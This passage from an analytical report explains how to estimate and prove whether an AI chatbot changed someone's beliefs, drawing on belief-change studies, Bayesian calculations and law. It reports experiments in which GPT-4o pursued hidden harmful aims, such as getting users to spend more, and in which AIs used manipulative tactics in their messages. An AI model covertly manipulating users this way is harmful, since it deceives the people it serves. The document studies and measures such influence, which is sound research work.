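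Even the petition result depended partly on the belief rating. The researchers offered each participant a petition that matched their final view, and counted a signature only if it also matched the AI's goal. Someone who switched to the AI's side could therefore be counted as a signer, which by itself would raise the number of signatures counted.

The definition of a belief change also affects any calibration. A participant who moved from 51 to 49 had switched sides, but one who fell from 95 to 55 had not. A verifier who cared about large changes would need to count the same data differently.

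### Judging belief change from a transcript

Conversation records also need calibration, because a verifier may want to use them to estimate how far a user's belief moved. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested such estimates with a dataset called Puppet, in which 1,035 people in the United States and United Kingdom asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the model had a hidden harmful aim, such as getting the user to spend more. In others, it had a hidden benevolent aim or no hidden aim. Participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

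The researchers first applied several existing methods for detecting manipulation to the transcripts. Most of the scores had almost no correlation with how much beliefs changed. The strongest correlation was only 0.14, for a general 1-to-5 rating of persuasiveness. Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that the AI used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its messages when instructed to and in 8.8% when not, yet the two versions often changed beliefs about equally. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change.

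Language models did better when Shen and colleagues gave them the transcript and the starting rating and asked them to predict the final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46. Shen and colleagues write in their abstract that models systematically underestimate belief change, but the study's results are mixed. The average actual change was +3.3 points, while GPT-4o predicted about 2 and Gemini and Llama predicted around 5 or 6.

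GPT-4o's predicted changes had a correlation of 0.46 with the real changes, but its errors were large. It missed by 14 points on average, and its root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 20.0 points. Predicting "no change" for everyone would have given a root-mean-square error of about 22, since the real changes had a standard deviation of roughly that size. The starting rating may also explain part of the correlation, because someone who starts at 95 has much more room to fall than to rise.

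Puppet therefore gives little support for inferring one person's belief change from a transcript. Comparing thousands of conversations might help a developer, if the errors average out. Shen and colleagues didn't measure behaviour, so their dataset can't be used to calibrate traces that people leave after the conversation. They recommend also measuring donations or other actions in future.

### Why laboratory rates may not carry over

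Participants in these experiments had little at stake when they acted. Akbulut and colleagues invented the charities and the supplements, and stopped participants from leaving the browser window to look them up. A transport official can check a forecast before she votes, and she has more to lose. Her vote could therefore be better evidence of belief than a click in a survey, but it could be worse evidence if she votes as the mayor tells her.

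Participants also acted within minutes, before other influences could interfere. The same click can have a different baseline in another country, so a likelihood ratio from Britain may be wrong for India.

Real petitions help with the first problem. In two experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website to sign. Conversations with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral conversation. The first experiment tested 15 versions of the AI, combining five models with three kinds of instruction. Across these versions, the effects on support for the petition and on signing it had a correlation of 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

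The first of these two figures is based on only 15 versions, so it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. Both figures also compare averages, so they can't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed. A verifier with one signature needs a person-by-person comparison. Costello and colleagues' experiment on conspiracy theories is one of the few studies that provide one.

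### Combining traces with Bayes' rule

Once a trace has a likelihood ratio, Bayes' rule shows how far it should change a verifier's opinion. In its odds form:

odds after the trace = odds before the trace × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance in five, or 20%.

Suppose the transport official has a vote on the city's transport board. She voted for the congestion charge in March and against it in June. Shortly before the second vote, she circulated a memo citing a nonexistent study. A chat record from May shows that she asked how well the charge would work, received the forecast about side streets and typed, "I hadn't thought of that." The numbers below are invented.

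| Trace | Hypothesis | Probability of the trace if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | A model helped to write the memo | 5% | 0.05% | 100 |
| Invented reference | The chatbot changed her belief (given that a model helped) | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| Chat record | The chatbot changed her belief | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Changed vote | The chatbot changed her belief | 60% | 15% | 4 |

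If half of all such memos involve a model, the initial odds that this one did are 1 to 1. The reference raises them to 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

To estimate whether the chatbot changed her belief, suppose that it changes the minds of one in five officials who use it this way, which gives odds of 1 to 4. The reference leaves these odds unchanged, because an official who needed a footnote is as likely to paste it in as one who was convinced. The chat record raises the odds to 3 to 4 (43%), and the changed vote then raises them to 3 to 1 (75%).

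The second row applies only once the verifier knows that a model helped. Before that, an invented reference makes a changed belief more probable, because a chatbot can't persuade someone who never saw its answer. If the memo's writer could have seen the forecast only while preparing the memo, the probability starts at 10% (half of one in five) and rises to almost 20%. More invented references could not raise it past 20%.

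The final 75% depends heavily on the inputs. If the mayor dropped the charge in May and most of the board followed, she might have voted against it in 60% of cases anyway. That would make the vote's ratio 1 and leave the probability at 43%. If the vote had a ratio of 1.2, like the actions in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, the result would be 47%. With the original ratios, a verifier who started at 5% instead of 20% would end at 39%. Nobody has measured these quantities for officials, so a verifier should report a range.

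### Traces with a shared cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if, once we know whether her belief changed, learning about one trace doesn't change the probability of the other. Suppose she also gave a speech against the charge. On its own, the speech has the same probabilities as the vote, 60% and 15%, so its ratio is also 4. Multiplying gives 3/4 × 4 × 4 = 12, or odds of 12 to 1 (92%).

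But suppose board members who vote against a scheme always explain their vote in a speech, and other members don't speak. The probability of seeing both the vote and the speech is then still 60% if the chatbot changed her mind and 15% if it didn't, so their combined ratio is 4, not 16, and the right answer is still 75%.

In general, the verifier has to ask how probable the second trace is given the first:

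ratio for the speech = P(speech | vote, belief changed) / P(speech | vote, belief unchanged) = 1 / 1 = 1

Many of the traces in a real case overlap in this way. If ten colleagues repeat her claim after hearing it from her, their statements aren't ten separate pieces of evidence about the chatbot. A single order from the mayor could explain her vote, her speech and a cut to the camera budget. The chat record adds more evidence because it came before the vote and has a different origin. But if she had already begun to doubt the charge in April, those doubts might have led her both to the chatbot and to the vote.

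### Faked traces

Traces can share a cause, as when a single operator runs thousands of accounts that repeat a claim. A verifier who counts each post separately would then count the same trace many times. The verifier should first group the posts by who probably controls the accounts, and treat each group as one trace.

Some people have reasons to fake traces of AI influence or to remove real ones. Someone suing a chatbot's developer might edit a transcript to add "you convinced me". An official's rival might insert a nonexistent study into the official's memo to suggest that AI wrote it, and a firm that sells influence campaigns might invent people it had persuaded to impress its clients. Someone who wants to hide AI influence can delete a conversation or rewrite a sentence.

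Even a small chance of forgery greatly weakens a strong trace. In the example above, an invented reference appears in only 0.05% of memos written without a model. If there is a 1% chance that someone planted one in such a memo, the likelihood ratio falls from 100 (5% / 0.05%) to about 5 (5% / 1.05%). Extra invented references don't help, because a forger can plant several as easily as one.

A second copy that someone else controls is more useful. The official's screenshot is weak evidence by itself, but it can be checked against the developer's stored record, which should contain the same words with the same timestamp. A forger would need access to both. A verifier should also consider who benefits from each trace and give more weight to traces that harm the person who supplied them.

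### Small effects in large groups

Many of the effects a verifier might want to prove are small. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read short summaries of two events, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Participants were randomly assigned summaries from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote with no political instructions, a liberal framing or a conservative one. The AI summaries were factually accurate.

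Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after reading Wikipedia and 3.57 after reading the ordinary AI summaries. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation of the answers gives a standardized effect, d, which can be compared across studies. The ordinary summaries had a d of 0.14 and the liberal framing 0.28, while the conservative framing moved opinions 0.13 in the conservative direction.

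The size of d determines how many people a study needs. For two groups of equal size:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For an effect of 0.1, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.01 = 1,568, or about 1,600 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.14 takes about 800 per group. Shu and colleagues had about 478 per group if the four groups were equal, which gives only a 58% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14. Studies with such low power tend to overestimate the effects they do detect, so the true influence of the ordinary summaries may be smaller than measured, though the result for the liberal framing is more secure.

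Even a reliable group-level effect would not show which readers the summaries influenced. Shu and colleagues measured opinions only after the reading, and those opinions do little to identify them. If the opinions follow a bell curve, a random reader of the AI summaries is more liberal than a random Wikipedia reader 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the summaries had no effect. Under the same assumption, an opinion one standard deviation more liberal than the Wikipedia readers' average is only 1.14 times as likely among readers of the AI summaries as among Wikipedia readers. The ordinary summaries' effect was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analyzed separately.

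Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that he had half expected to find no effect. He thinks they found one because few people knew about the events. Summaries of the attacks of 11 September 2001, he thinks, would probably have changed nothing. He says the effect might accumulate over many uses of a chatbot, but that this needs further research.

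Before-and-after ratings make small effects easier to detect, because they remove much of the variation between people. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the number of people needed to detect an effect of 0.1 falls from 1,568 to about 560 per group.

### Designs that supply the counterfactual

A verifier has to decide what to compare the chatbot with before choosing a design. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had British participants research two of four political topics, using either a chatbot or a search engine. Research made participants believe true statements more and false ones less, compared with the topics they hadn't researched. This effect was 0.26 on the study's scale, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine added 0.02 (interval −0.09 to 0.13). The chatbots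 clearly changed beliefs compared with no research, but not detectably compared with searching. The interval is wide enough to include a difference half as large as the effect of research.

Luettgau and colleagues call field data that link chatbot use to later attitudes "extremely sparse". Staggered releases could provide some. Suppose a developer launches a feature in one region in January and in a similar region in July, and researchers survey both regions in December and June. If belief in a claim that the chatbot often makes rises from 20% to 26% in the first region and from 19% to 22% in the second, the estimated influence is 6 − 3 = 3 percentage points. This assumes that belief would otherwise have risen equally in both regions, and a synthetic control relies on a similar assumption. If people in the second region hear the claim from friends in the first, the estimate will be too low.

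The main drawback is that most people in a region never ask the chatbot about the subject, which dilutes the average effect. According to Luettgau and colleagues, as many as 13% of eligible UK voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote before the 2024 election. An effect of 0.1 on those people alone would average 0.013 over all voters. Detecting that average would take about 93,000 people per group by the formula above.

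Randomly varying outputs avoids much of this problem. The developer randomly gives each user who asks a particular question one of two versions of the answer, then surveys both groups. Everyone surveyed has asked the question, so selection can't explain a difference between the groups. But the test measures only the difference between the two answers' effects on beliefs. If both answers make the same forecast in different words, the test can't measure how much the forecast itself changed beliefs.

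When randomisation isn't possible, a verifier can register claims by writing down which claims a model is making, who might repeat them and by what date, before looking for any repetition. Without such a list, a verifier who checks 200 claims, each with a 5% chance of a coincidental match, should expect ten matches even if the model influenced nobody. The list should also include similar claims that the model isn't making, to show how often people would say such things anyway. Registration prevents the verifier from choosing the matches afterwards, but it doesn't rule out that the model and the people who match it drew on a common source.

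All of these designs raise questions of consent. Participants in Puppet agreed to join a study but didn't know about the hidden aims until the researchers explained them at the end, and they could withdraw their data. Akbulut and colleagues ended their study with a video and a compulsory quiz to make sure people understood what had been invented. A developer who varies answers in a live product has no such session at the end, and users who know exactly what is being varied may respond differently.

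A reasonable compromise would be for developers to ask users for general permission, vary only between equally accurate answers, and publish the tests afterwards. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, but the volunteers would still be assigned to answers at random, so the estimate would be valid for them. Linking chats to votes, donations or public posts needs separate permission, even when the developer changes none of the answers, because the combined records can reveal much more about a person than either record alone.

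### Standards of proof

The amount of evidence a verifier needs depends on what they must prove. A scientist usually wants a result that chance would rarely produce. A civil court in England or the United States generally asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, so the official's 75% would meet that standard and 47% would not.

Group results can sometimes give a probability for an individual. In the finance experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, 65% of participants switched funds after talking to the manipulative AI, compared with 35% after reading the cards. So at least 30 of every 65 who switched after talking to the AI, or 46%, would not have switched with the cards. Of those who became much surer of their first choice after talking to the AI, at least 66% would not have done so with the cards. That is more than half, but courts are often reluctant to decide what happened to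 one person from statistics about a group.

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission looks for a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

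The ban therefore includes a counterfactual about a decision, not a belief. It also covers groups and likely harm, so a regulator could probably rely on a well-designed experiment without identifying a victim. But such an experiment can't easily establish the harm, because it would be unethical to harm participants seriously. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately kept the stakes below the Act's threshold for this reason.

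The law of misrepresentation deals with false statements that lead somebody into a contract or a loss. In English law, the claimant must show that they relied on the statement, but it need not be their only reason for acting. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), a man won his claim even though he had lent money to a company partly because its directors lied about how they would use it and partly because he misunderstood the security for the loan.

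Reliance doesn't always require belief either. In *Zurich Insurance v Hayward* (2016), an insurer settled an injury claim it suspected was exaggerated, because a judge might have believed the claim. When proof of the fraud emerged, the UK Supreme Court allowed the insurer to undo the settlement. A customer who acted on a false statement from a seller's chatbot might likewise be able to prove reliance without proving they fully believed the statement.
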